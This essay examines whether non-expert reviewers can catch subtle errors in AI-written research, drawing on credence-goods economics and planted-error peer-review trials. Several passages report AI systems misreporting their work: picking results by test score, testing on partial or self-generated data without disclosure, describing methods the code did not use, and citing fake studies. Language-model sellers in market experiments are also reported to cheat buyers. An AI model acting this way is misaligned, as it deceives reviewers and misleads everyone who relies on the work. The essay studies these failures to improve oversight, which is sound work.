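# Can non-expert reviewers detect subtle errors in AI-written technical and research work?

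## The reviewing problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Review is the step at which someone other than the author decides whether work is fit to publish, fund or act on. Journals, funding agencies, companies and governments depend on it, and the reviewer often could not have produced the work. AI systems make this more common because they write faster than people can read. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 complete machine-learning papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. In roughly three weeks, 55 volunteer experts reviewed 140 of them.

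Few experiments have measured how often reviewers without the relevant expertise catch AI-written research that looks sound but is invalid. Most of the evidence comes from related cases, in which experts read AI-written papers, people read human-written ones, or AI systems do the reviewing.

### A result chosen by its test score

A machine-learning researcher normally divides the data into three parts: a training set to fit the model, a validation set to compare variants, and a test set, used once at the end, to estimate how the chosen variant will perform on new data. Suppose the researcher instead scores five variants on the test set and reports the highest score. If every variant has a true accuracy of 70%, the test set holds 1,000 examples, and the chance errors are independent, the highest score will average about 71.7%. With a hundred variants, it will average about 73.6%. The excess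 over 70% is due to chance, so it won't carry over to new data.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, select results in this way. They had each system choose which of five candidate experiments, ranked by training and validation performance, to carry forward. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the top-ranked candidate had the worst one, and changed nothing else. The AI Scientist v2 picked the top-ranked candidate in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It picked the bottom-ranked candidate in none of the trials before and 49% after. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less.

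The resulting paper reports a method, a dataset and a test accuracy. The accuracy comes from a real run, and the prose may be flawless. But the paper omits the four discarded candidates and the rule used to discard them, both of which are in the system's logs. A careful reader might ask how the model was chosen but could not find out from the paper. In two other runs, Agent Laboratory tested its method on only part of the supplied data, or on data it had generated itself, and the papers disclosed neither.

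Human reviewers have passed a paper with a comparable fault. For *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One of them, about a training technique that failed to help neural networks generalise, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. When the team examined the code, it found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap.

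The workshop had a modest bar, accepting 70% of submissions, as Yamada, Lange and colleagues noted in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). The team still considered the workshop paper technically sound, so it is debatable how much the overlap weakens it. Their judgement seems generous, because the paper makes a claim about generalisation, and a test set that shares so much with the training set is a poor way to measure that.

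### Reviewers, errors and rates

A *non-expert reviewer* is someone who judges a piece of work without the knowledge needed to produce or fully check it. Whether a reviewer is a non-expert depends on the claim being judged. A statistician who reads a paper on protein folding, for example, may be an expert on its regression but not on its assay. Peer reviewers can be non-experts too. One of the workshop reviewers above recommended acceptance with a confidence score of 2, which on that form means that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

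Managers and officials are routinely in this position. Cross (2026) reports in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* that the mayor of Wellington said that AI had written large chunks of a consultancy report on the council's staffing, and that the report double-counted staff and overstated expenses by $21.5 million. A manager with sensible views on whether a council employs too many people may still be unable to check a headcount without the payroll records.

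An *invalidating error* is a mistake that, once known, removes the support for a main claim of the work. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, built a collection of test papers containing such errors. They had a language model list the key claims of a published paper and then rewrite passages to undermine one of them. They distinguished these errors from limitations, such as a gap in the literature review or a missing ablation (an experiment that removes one component of a method to see what it contributes). Graduate-level researchers examined 58 of the planted errors and accepted 57 as real. A claim can still be true after it loses its support. For example, a theorem can be true although its published proof is broken, and a reviewer is still right to reject the proof.

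The *detection rate* is the share of invalid work, or of planted errors, that a reviewer catches. The *false alarm rate* is the share of valid work that the reviewer wrongly rejects or flags. Neither figure means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. In an audit by Luo and colleagues, a language model given only the finished paper flagged 47% of the projects that contained a methodological fault and 44.3% of those that did not, so its flags barely distinguished faulty projects from sound ones. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a later figure for the same audit, with 53.7% of verdicts correct from the paper alone, on a set where random guessing would get 50%.

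### Written by AI, good, and correct

People discussing AI-written work often conflate three questions: whether an AI wrote the text, whether the work is good, and whether it is correct. Whether non-experts can detect errors is a question about correctness only.

Software can be quite good at detecting whether an AI wrote a paper. *Science or Slop?* (2026) pairs 390 AI-written papers with human-written papers on the same research problems, and its best single measure identifies the AI-written one in about 90% of pairs. The measures track how coherent a paper's reasoning is, so they have some bearing on quality. But a reader who knows that an AI wrote a paper still doesn't know whether its conclusion follows. Human authorship doesn't guarantee sound work either. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published machine-learning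 papers, and people who examined 316 of the flagged issues confirmed 263 of them. Knowing who or what wrote a paper can still change how much invalid work a reviewer should expect before reading it.

Quality is harder to separate from correctness, because the two often go together. The experts who reviewed the FARS papers had the code, logs and raw data, and they flagged integrity problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest overall score, against 2% of those that gave the highest score any paper received. This does not mean that a non-expert can judge a paper's validity from a general impression of it. Part of the correlation arises because reviewers who find a fault, such as an invented result in the logs, lower the paper's score. The same experts also rated presentation higher than soundness (2.46 against 2.15 on a four-point scale), and presentation is the part that a non-expert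 is best placed to judge. A correct result can also be trivial, which gives an editor good reason to reject it but does not make it invalid.

### What one review does to the share of invalid work

An example with invented numbers shows how the two rates combine. An organisation receives 100 AI-written reports, of which 20 are invalid. Its reviewer catches 30% of the invalid reports and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones. The reviewer therefore rejects 6 invalid and 8 valid reports, and approves 14 invalid and 72 valid ones. Invalid reports make up 16.3% of the 86 approved, compared with 20% of those received.

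That is a small gain from reading 100 reports. A rejection is also weak evidence that a report is flawed, since 8 of the 14 rejected reports were valid.

The general formula uses the base rate *b* (the share of work that is invalid before review), the detection rate *d* and the false alarm rate *f*.

Share of approved work that is invalid = *b*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

With the same reviewer, the result moves with the base rate as follows.

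| Invalid before review | Reports approved, of 100 | Invalid among the approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 | 3.9% |
| 10% | 88 | 8.0% |
| 20% | 86 | 16.3% |
| 30% | 84 | 25.0% |
| 50% | 80 | 43.8% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Approval multiplies the odds that a report is invalid by (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *f*), which here is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. When the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, the factor is 1 and approval does not change the odds, however many reports the reviewer rejects. The language model that read only the papers comes close to this. With its detection and false alarm rates, a 20% base rate of invalid reports would fall only to 19.2% among approved reports.

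To lower the invalid share of approved work from 16.3% to 5% with the same false alarm rate, the reviewer would have to catch about 81% of invalid reports. Doubling the detection rate to 60% would lower the share only to 10%. Halving the base rate, with no improvement in the reviewer, would lower it to 8%. A second reviewer would help to the extent that they caught errors the first one missed.

Real base rates for AI-written work are uncertain and vary enormously with the kind of work. The FARS reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers they read (27.9%). This is a rough guide at best, because an integrity flag can concern an invented citation that no main claim depends on, and some invalid papers surely escaped a flag. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a smaller test in which four of seven AI-written manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. Voss (2026),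 in *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error*, reports that OpenAI withdrew three of 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts (0.4%) within a day of releasing them, a figure that counts only problems found in that day. An organisation that relies on non-expert approval will also struggle to learn its own base rate, because the invalid reports it has approved are the ones its reviewer failed to notice.

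### Subtle and gross errors

A gross error is one that reviewers can see with what they already have, such as a total that exceeds the sum of its parts or a conclusion that contradicts the abstract. An error is subtle if finding it takes a calculation, fact or document that the reviewer lacks. Whether an error is subtle therefore depends as much on the reviewer as on the error, and has little to do with the error's size.

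The withdrawn mathematics papers are an example of a missing calculation. Voss reports that a single wrong sign carried through into two dependent proofs and led to the withdrawal of all three papers. The sign was visible on the page, but only someone able to redo the derivation could know it was wrong.

Sometimes a reviewer needs only one more fact to catch an error. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) includes an account by a researcher in computational complexity who had an AI write a whole paper from eight prompts. The AI proved the main result unaided, but in a corollary it assumed that one class of problems contains another, which is an open question. The researcher noticed because specialists know which such questions are open. To a non-expert, the assumption would have looked like any other technical statement in the paper. After the researcher pointed out the error,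 the AI fixed the argument with a different approach.

Even an enormous error can be subtle by this definition. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 AI-written papers and found one that reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scores run from 0 to 1. The system had computed an internal quantity and presented it as the benchmark score. A reader who knows the scale will spot the error immediately, but to anyone else the paper seems to report a modest improvement over a baseline of 1,537,927.99 and draw a reasonable conclusion.

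When a reviewer lacks a necessary document, intelligence and general knowledge may not help at all. Another paper in the same audit reported a score within 3% of what the auditors obtained when they reran the code. The paper described an algorithm with a compact integer encoding and a fast approximate cost model. The code instead used ordinary sets and ran the full simulator at every step. Even a world expert who had only the paper would have had no code to check the description against. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) argues similarly that an AI reviewer with only a paper's text would have no way to tell if every ablation study in the paper were invented.

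*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a health-care report for a Canadian provincial government that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. An official with no medical training could have checked whether the studies existed by searching for their titles. Checking whether a real study supports the sentence that cites it is much harder, and Meng and colleagues left that check out of their audit.

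Omissions are especially hard to catch because the text contains nothing to check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. Together the systems caught 93, although Litvak did not measure how many false alarms they raised. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. To notice a deletion, a reviewer has to know that a paper of that kind should contain the missing detail.

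## Why buyers of expert work cannot judge its quality

A reviewer who approves work they cannot check is in much the same position as a car owner who pays a mechanic. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and some have run experiments on which rules protect the buyer. They were thinking mainly of repairs and medicine, so their results only partly apply to AI-written research.

### Search, experience and credence goods

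In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a *search good*, such as clothes, by inspecting it in the shop, but has to use an *experience good*, such as wine, to judge it. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Their typical example was repair work. A driver whose car starts again after a mechanic replaces the engine knows that the car works, but not whether an oil change would have been enough. A patient who recovers after an operation cannot tell whether they would have recovered without it.

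Sellers seem to take advantage of this. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. It also cites a US government survey estimating that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. The Swiss comparison suggests that patients who can judge the advice get different treatment. Neither figure proves deceit, since a surgeon may sincerely believe the operation is needed.

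*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes two ways economists use the term "credence good". In the first, as with car repairs, buyers don't know what they need but can tell whether the problem has been fixed. In the second, as with organic food, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it. AI-written research is often closer to the second. A ministry that orders a forecast of hospital demand may never learn whether the forecast was sound. The theory and experiments below, however, use the first meaning.

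### The mechanic and the customer

Dulleck and Kerschbamer reduced the situation to a small model. A customer has either a minor problem or a serious one and knows only how likely each is. The seller posts one price for a cheap treatment and another for a costly one. The customer sees the prices and decides whether to go ahead. The seller then diagnoses the problem correctly, picks a treatment and sends a bill. The costly treatment fixes either problem, while the cheap one fixes only the minor problem. The customer gets full value from a treatment that works and nothing from one that fails.

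This leaves room for three failures:

- **Undertreatment:** the customer has a serious problem and gets the cheap treatment, which fails.
- **Overtreatment:** the customer has a minor problem and gets the costly treatment, which works but wastes money.
- **Overcharging:** the seller provides the cheap treatment and bills for the costly one.

Undertreatment is the only one that the customer can notice unaided, because the car still doesn't start.

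Two conditions limit what the seller can do. *Liability* holds the seller responsible, as a warranty does, if the treatment fails to solve the problem, and so rules out undertreatment. *Verifiability* means that the buyer can see which treatment the seller performed, and it rules out overcharging. A mechanic who hands over the old part provides some verifiability, because the customer can see that it was removed, but the customer may not know whether it needed replacing.

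### Why either rule should be enough

In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, the two problems are equally likely, and fixing either is worth 10 points to the buyer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and the expensive one costs 6, so appropriate treatment costs 4 on average and creates a gain of 6 for the buyer and seller to share. Each gets 1.6 points if they don't trade, and prices are whole numbers.

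With neither rule, a selfish seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 points to the buyer on average. The buyer will pay at most 3, because a price of 4 would leave only 1 point, less than the 1.6 from staying away. But at a price of 3 the seller would also earn only 1 point, so nobody trades, although an honest trade would have left both better off.

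Under liability, the seller has to fix the problem. She still charges the higher price every time, but the buyer can now count on 10 points of value and will pay up to 8. The seller provides the cheapest treatment that works, which costs her 4 on average, so she earns 4 and the buyer keeps 2. She still overcharges buyers with minor problems, but this only moves money from buyer to seller and wastes nothing.

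Under verifiability, the seller can still provide the wrong treatment, but she must charge that treatment's price, so she will prefer whichever treatment earns her more. If she posts 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the costly one, she earns 4 either way and gains nothing by cheating. A buyer can work this out from the prices, and expects to pay 8 on average and come out 2 ahead. Unequal margins would earn the seller less, because buyers would see the incentive to cheat and either pay less or stay away.

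Each rule should therefore deliver the whole gain of 6. But people have to do more for the verifiability argument to hold. The seller has to choose prices that remove her own temptation, and the buyer has to understand why those prices are reassuring.

### What happened in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions on 936 undergraduates, who earned about 14 euros each on average. The students traded for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. The team created 16 versions of the market by switching four features on or off: liability, verifiability, whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether sellers competed for buyers. The table gives the results for the versions with neither recognition nor competition. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

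| | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Serious problems undertreated | 53% | ruled out | 60% | ruled out |
| Buyer's average points per round | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

Liability had nearly all the effect the theory predicted, but verifiability had almost none. Buyers in markets without liability earned less than the 1.6 they would have received by never trading.

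The prices explain most of the failure. The most common offer under verifiability was 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the costly one. At these prices the seller earns 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the costly one, so she has a reason to undertreat. The offer looks fair because both sides would earn 3 points on average if the seller were honest, but a buyer who accepts it from a seller who always undertreats loses 1 point on average. Sellers posted prices with equal margins on both treatments in only about 4% of cases, and even then they often overtreated. Under verifiability, 16% of sellers provided the appropriate treatment in every round regardless of incentives, while 39% always provided the cheap one.

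Reputation and competition did not make up for missing liability. When buyers could recognise sellers but neither liability nor verifiability applied, trade rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. Undertreatment stayed above 50%, and the rise in efficiency from 18% to 27% was not statistically significant. Competition without either rule raised trade to 73% and lowered prices, but efficiency was only 13%. Verifiability worked better when combined with competition and recognition, but its efficiency of 46% was still far below the 84% from liability alone.

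Buyers did learn from bad experiences. After a successful treatment, 57% traded again in the next round, compared with 32% after undertreatment. But they learned slowly, partly because buyers with minor problems cannot be undertreated. The cheap treatment works for them, even if the seller would also have used it on a serious problem.

The experiment makes liability look more effective than it would be outside the laboratory, where its effect depends on enforcement. The software removed the option to undertreat, so no buyer had to notice a failure, prove it or collect compensation.

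### Language models as sellers and buyers

Two later studies put language models into the same kind of market. Both kept the values and treatment costs of the 2011 experiment, had four sellers compete for four buyers, and gave nothing to a seller without customers. A seller will therefore accept a price of 3 even with neither liability nor verifiability, because a profit of 1 point is better than none. Theory then predicts that all buyers receive the cheap treatment and total income is 12 points per market, compared with 24 points when either rule applies.

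Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran single-round markets with different mixes of people and language models. When models played both sides and no liability rule applied, no trade succeeded, because the selling models set high prices and intended to cheat, and the buying models stayed out of the market. Markets with people on both sides were much more efficient, because some sellers were honest and buyers trusted sellers more than purely selfish ones would deserve. Liability had a positive effect on the human markets, but verifiability again did not.

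When people bought from language models, markets were generally less efficient than all-human ones, and the models earned more than human sellers at the buyers' expense. The most worrying case involved models that had data from earlier human markets and operated under verifiability. They set the prices that theory would recommend, attracted more buyers, and then undertreated them on a large scale. The prices seem to have led buyers to trust the models more than they should have.

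Erlei also let human sellers delegate their decisions to a model. Most did, and more did when they could choose the model's goal. The two most popular goals were the seller's own profit and the total gain to both sides. When buyers could see which goal a seller had chosen, sellers who had chosen their own profit lost customers, and the market became very efficient even without liability or verifiability. These gains disappeared when buyers could not see the goal. However, the experiment guaranteed that the disclosed goal was the real one, whereas a company can publish generous instructions and run its model on different ones. Erlei accepts that disclosure may need some regulation before buyers can rely on it.

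In the follow-up, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) filled every role with GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. They compared four versions of the selling agents: one with no special goal, one selfish, one averse to unequal outcomes and one that valued total gains. They simulated 50 single-round markets per condition, and 15 markets of 16 rounds each in the conditions with repeated trade.

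In single rounds, the markets mostly broke down unless a liability rule applied or the sellers valued total gains, and the sellers who valued total gains attracted buyers with ruinously low prices. Over 16 rounds, most buyers entered the market, but only because competition drove prices down. Sellers whose goals did not include other people's welfare kept cheating. The buying agents looked at price levels and ignored margins, much as the students seem to have done in 2011. Verifiability did no better than having no rule, and reputation had small and inconsistent effects. Far more buyers traded than in the 2011 human data, and more of the trade went to a few sellers.

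Both studies concern honesty. The models acting as sellers received a free and perfectly accurate diagnosis of every buyer's problem, so neither study measured what happens when a model is confident and wrong. Both also used an abstract game that listed cheating as an option, which may reveal little about how a model behaves while writing a paper. Still, they show that replacing people with language models does not fix the market, and that liability remains the most dependable rule.

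### Buyers and sellers of AI-written research

In research, the buyer is whoever accepts the work and acts on it, such as a journal, a manager or a grant agency. The seller is the person or firm that hands the work over. An AI system cannot pay a penalty, so it makes little sense to hold it liable. The roles are clear when a government hires a consultancy but less clear inside an organisation. An analyst who has a model write a report is the buyer of the model's work and the seller of the report to her manager, and she may understand the report no better than he does.

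Undertreatment in research means leaving out work that the conclusion needs. Agent Laboratory did this when it tested a method on only part of the supplied data. Overcharging means describing work other than the work performed, as in the paper whose text described a fast approximate cost model while its code ran the full simulator. Overtreatment would be forty pages of extra experiments on a question that a simple count could settle. Those pages cost an AI system's operator very little, so most of what they waste is readers' time.

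Liability could mean a refund, a penalty, or a fee that the client withholds until the work passes an independent test. A journal's closest equivalent is retraction, which does some damage to the author's reputation but does not compensate anyone who relied on the paper. All of these require someone to show that the work failed. Erlei and Meub note that fraud and negligence by experts are often impossible to prove. A wrong headcount is fairly easy to prove from payroll records, but a bad forecast is harder because a sound forecast can also turn out wrong.

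Verifiability would mean access to a paper's code, logs and raw data. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes something similar for journals, with a 1,500-word brief for human readers and an unlimited appendix for machines to check. But a non-expert who can see which analysis the seller ran may still not know which one the question required. The students in the 2011 experiment had an easier task, since they knew the costs of both treatments and could have worked out the seller's incentives with simple arithmetic. Most sellers nevertheless chose prices that rewarded undertreatment, and many buyers accepted them.

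A second opinion protects a buyer only if the second person can diagnose the problem, and it can be expensive. Dulleck and Kerschbamer quote Darby and Karni's remark that it is easier to repair a transmission while it is open for inspection than to reassemble it and start again elsewhere. Similarly, someone checking a proof may have to redo much of the derivation.

Splitting the job may work better. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) shows that, in its model, the best possible outcome is always attainable if one agent diagnoses the problem and another treats it. In research, an independent statistician could decide which tests a question needs before an AI system runs them. The statistician would then have no stake in making the question look easy. This still requires an expert, but perhaps for an afternoon instead of a month.

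A seller's reputation reflects the quality of its work only if buyers find out about its failures. If a careless analysis reaches the right answer by luck, the buyer has no reason to think less of the seller. The same is true of a customer whose problem was minor enough for a cheap treatment to fix. AI products also change with each version, so a seller may have earned its good record with a model it no longer uses.

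### Certification when polished papers are cheap

Buyers who cannot judge work themselves can rely on someone who certifies it, such as a respected journal that accepts it or an independent auditor. Fourie (2026), in *Messy Research, Certification and the Monetization of Science*, models how the value of such certification changes as AI improves.

In the model, authors differ in the quality of their research, and better authors can polish a manuscript more easily. AI makes polishing easier for everyone and narrows the better authors' advantage. Beyond some point, polish no longer fully distinguishes strong authors' papers from weak authors' papers. AI also lets more authors enter, and Fourie assumes the newcomers are weaker on average.

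A journal's stamp is worth the difference in average quality between certified and uncertified papers. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the journal certifies only papers above 0.8, so certified papers average 0.9. If only authors above 0.6 can produce a paper, uncertified papers average 0.7 and the stamp is worth 0.2. If AI lowers that threshold to 0.3, uncertified papers average 0.55 and the stamp is worth 0.35, even though certified papers are no better.

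This result depends on who the newcomers are. Fourie notes that uncertified work might not get worse if AI mainly helps people with excellent ideas who previously could not write or code well enough. It also assumes that the journal checks the work it certifies.

A second version of the model drops that assumption. It has 1,000 potential authors, of whom 200 write good papers, and a journal that can check 500 submissions. The journal rejects every weak paper it checks and certifies everything else, including the papers it never reads. With 500 submissions, it makes no mistakes. With 700, it leaves two in seven unread and certifies about 143 weak papers alongside the 200 good ones. With 1,000, it certifies 400 weak papers, twice the number of good ones.

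Fourie compares this to a predatory or badly compromised journal, since an honest journal would reject papers it could not read. Less obviously, a reviewer who reads the papers but flags flawed ones no more often than sound ones might as well have left them unread. An organisation that counts non-expert approvals as checks may therefore have much less reviewing capacity than it thinks.

Demand for peer review is growing. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. On one major submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the total number of acceptances stayed about the same.

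Achim's model suggests that extra volume is only part of the problem. An editor uses a project's ambition as a clue to the researcher's quality, and reviewers offer more time when they expect their reviews to establish more knowledge. When research becomes easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate ambitious work. The editor then spends more of the reviewers' time on weak papers, and the reviewers respond by offering less of it. Past a certain point, reviewing time and verified knowledge both stop rising and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would reduce neither.

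Buyers also have to understand a certificate for it to guide their choice. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two competing AI services, one more reliable but slower. All users notice the delay, but only some understand a certificate of reliability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra reliability is worth 10 to each user and the delay takes away 3. If only 20% of users understand the certificate, the average perceived benefit is 2, which is less than the 3 lost to the delay. On average, users therefore see the reliable service as worse by 1, although it is better by 7. In some cases in the model, both services end up unreliable, even though society would be better off if one were reliable.

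Zhang and colleagues conclude that certification and liability are not interchangeable. Certification helps buyers recognise quality, while liability makes poor quality expensive for the seller even if buyers cannot judge the work. A certificate for research would also have to make clear what it certifies. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying the quality of the knowledge separately from the human contribution to it, so that readers would not mistake a statement about authorship for one about correctness.

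### When the seller does not know either

A more serious weakness of the theory, when applied to AI-written research, is that it assumes the seller knows the truth and chooses whether to be honest about it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately set aside sellers who differ in their ability to diagnose, or who put too little effort into diagnosis. They considered these problems less specific to credence goods, but not less important. In AI-written research, they may be the main problem. For example, the sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn mathematics papers had no obvious benefit to the company.

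Incentives prevent fraud better than they prevent errors the seller doesn't know about. Suppose a firm sells 100 AI-written reports, 20 of them invalid, and pays a $10,000 penalty for each invalid report it delivers. If the firm knows which 20 are invalid, it will hold them back as long as each report sells for less than the penalty. Otherwise it can only check the reports, say at $500 each, with a method that finds 60% of the invalid ones, which it then repairs. Checking all 100 costs $50,000 and avoids 12 penalties worth $120,000, so the firm does it, but 8 invalid reports still reach clients. Doubling the penalty won't help the firm find those 8 unless a better check exists, and the firm may respond by raising its prices or leaving the market.

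The firm's behaviour also depends on how often clients discover errors. If they discover only one invalid report in four, checking avoids an average of $30,000 in penalties but still costs $50,000. The firm has no financial reason to check, so it sends out all 20 invalid reports. It hasn't lied, because it doesn't know which reports are invalid and finding out would cost too much. Many operators of AI systems are probably in a similar position, not committing fraud but not doing all they could to find errors. Liability can give them a reason to pay for checking, but it doesn't help when nobody knows how to do the check.

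### Research whose quality shows later

Buyers can often judge some kinds of research after using it, as they can judge a wine after drinking it, whereas a car repair is hard to judge even afterward. A buyer who uses the work will often find out whether a new algorithm speeds up the company's software, or whether a proposed material conducts electricity at the stated temperature. Other researchers may find out sooner by repeating the experiment.

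Reputation works better for experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge after using them. Dulleck and colleagues describe experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which sellers of such goods provided better value when they could build a reputation, and better still when they also had to compete. In the credence-goods experiment, neither reputation nor competition fixed a market without liability. Buyers of research can therefore benefit from paying, where possible, for work that can be tested later. A company might order a prediction of which customers will leave next quarter, rather than a report on why customers leave, and hold back half the fee until the quarter ends. The prediction could still come true for the wrong reasons, but a useless method would be unlikely to succeed repeatedly.

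This remedy can be too slow, and it costs money. A replication that takes two years is little help to an official who has to decide next month. Other work can never be tested this way. A council that cuts jobs because of an inflated headcount may see its services get worse, but it cannot rerun the year with the correct figure.

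## How many errors one reviewer finds, and what expertise adds

When a decision cannot wait until the work has been tested in use, someone has to find the errors by reading. Medical journals have measured how well their reviewers do this by deliberately adding errors to a paper, sending it out for review and counting how many the reviewers mention. The reviewers were qualified and the papers were human-written, so the results are not direct evidence about non-experts or AI-written research, but they do provide a baseline for judging how well non-experts perform.

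### Three trials with planted errors

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote up a fictitious trial of the heart drug propranolol for migraine, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent the manuscript to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 replied. On average, these reviewers found about 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, which is an invalidating error that takes no knowledge of propranolol to spot. Still, of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation, 117 wanted to reject the paper and only 15 wanted to accept it as it stood.

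In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Some reviewers found none and nobody found more than five, according to the team's summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*.

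The team mainly wanted to know whether reviewers do better when they cannot see the authors' names or have to sign their reports. Neither condition changed how many weaknesses they found. But reviewers who could not see the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a reviewer's verdict can depend on things other than the faults in the paper.

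The largest of the three trials involved 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that each reviewer was due to receive the same three papers during the study, and that each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%. They found about one in five of the minor errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022). Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost two for major errors, so it was not unusual for a reviewer to find none or five.

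Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. Randomised trials assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike, and a biased procedure can make the groups differ. Courses on clinical trials cover this, and the error is visible in the methods section. Even so, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject a paper mentioned it, compared with over 60% of those who rejected one. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context, which presumably take some knowledge from outside the paper to detect.

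### Counting errors and counting papers

A detection rate can measure the share of errors reviewers find or the share of invalid papers they reject. The two can differ widely, and the second matters more to an editor. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers found fewer than a third of the errors, but roughly two in three recommended rejecting the first paper, which was invalid (70% of those who stayed in the study and 58% of those who dropped out after that paper).

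The chance that a reviewer notices at least one error depends heavily on how many the researchers planted. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each major error, and the chances are independent. The reviewer will then notice at least one error 96% of the time if there are nine, 66% if there are three, and 30% if there is one. In practice the chances are not independent, since someone who skims will miss most of the errors, and a reviewer may notice an error without judging it fatal. Still, a reviewer has more chances to catch a problem in a paper with nine major errors than in OpenAI's withdrawn mathematics manuscripts, which failed because of one wrong sign.

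None of the three trials gives a false alarm rate either, because every reviewer received a paper with errors added, so rejecting it was always right. To measure how often reviewers reject sound papers, the researchers would have had to send the unaltered originals to a comparison group.

### What training changed

The *BMJ* trial, described in full in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), was designed to test training. After reviewing the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a day-long workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group received similar material to study at home, and a control group received no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

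| Average major errors found, of nine | Control | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Training seems to have helped reviewers find nearly one more error than the control group on the second paper. But all three groups had found about 2.6 errors on average on the first paper, so about half of that gap comes from the control group doing worse than before. On the third paper the gap was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once the team adjusted for results on the first paper and for the number of comparisons.

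Training had a clearer effect on verdicts. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group recommended rejection, compared with 84% of the workshop group and 76% of the control group. The trained reviewers also found more errors, so they were probably not just being harsher. But the trial included no sound papers, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference came from better judgement and how much from harshness.

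*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled 22 randomised trials from medical journals. Training did not improve the quality of reviewers' reports, and checklists did not improve the final manuscripts. Asking reviewers to sign their reports improved the reports slightly and made rejection less likely.

Adding a statistical reviewer helped most, raising the quality of the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations. This is encouraging, but it rests on two trials at one Spanish journal, with 105 manuscripts analysed in total. Both trials also used a scale that measures how fully and clearly a paper describes the research, not how good the research is. A statistician who gets authors to explain their methods makes errors easier to find, but the trials did not measure whether the journal then published fewer invalid papers.

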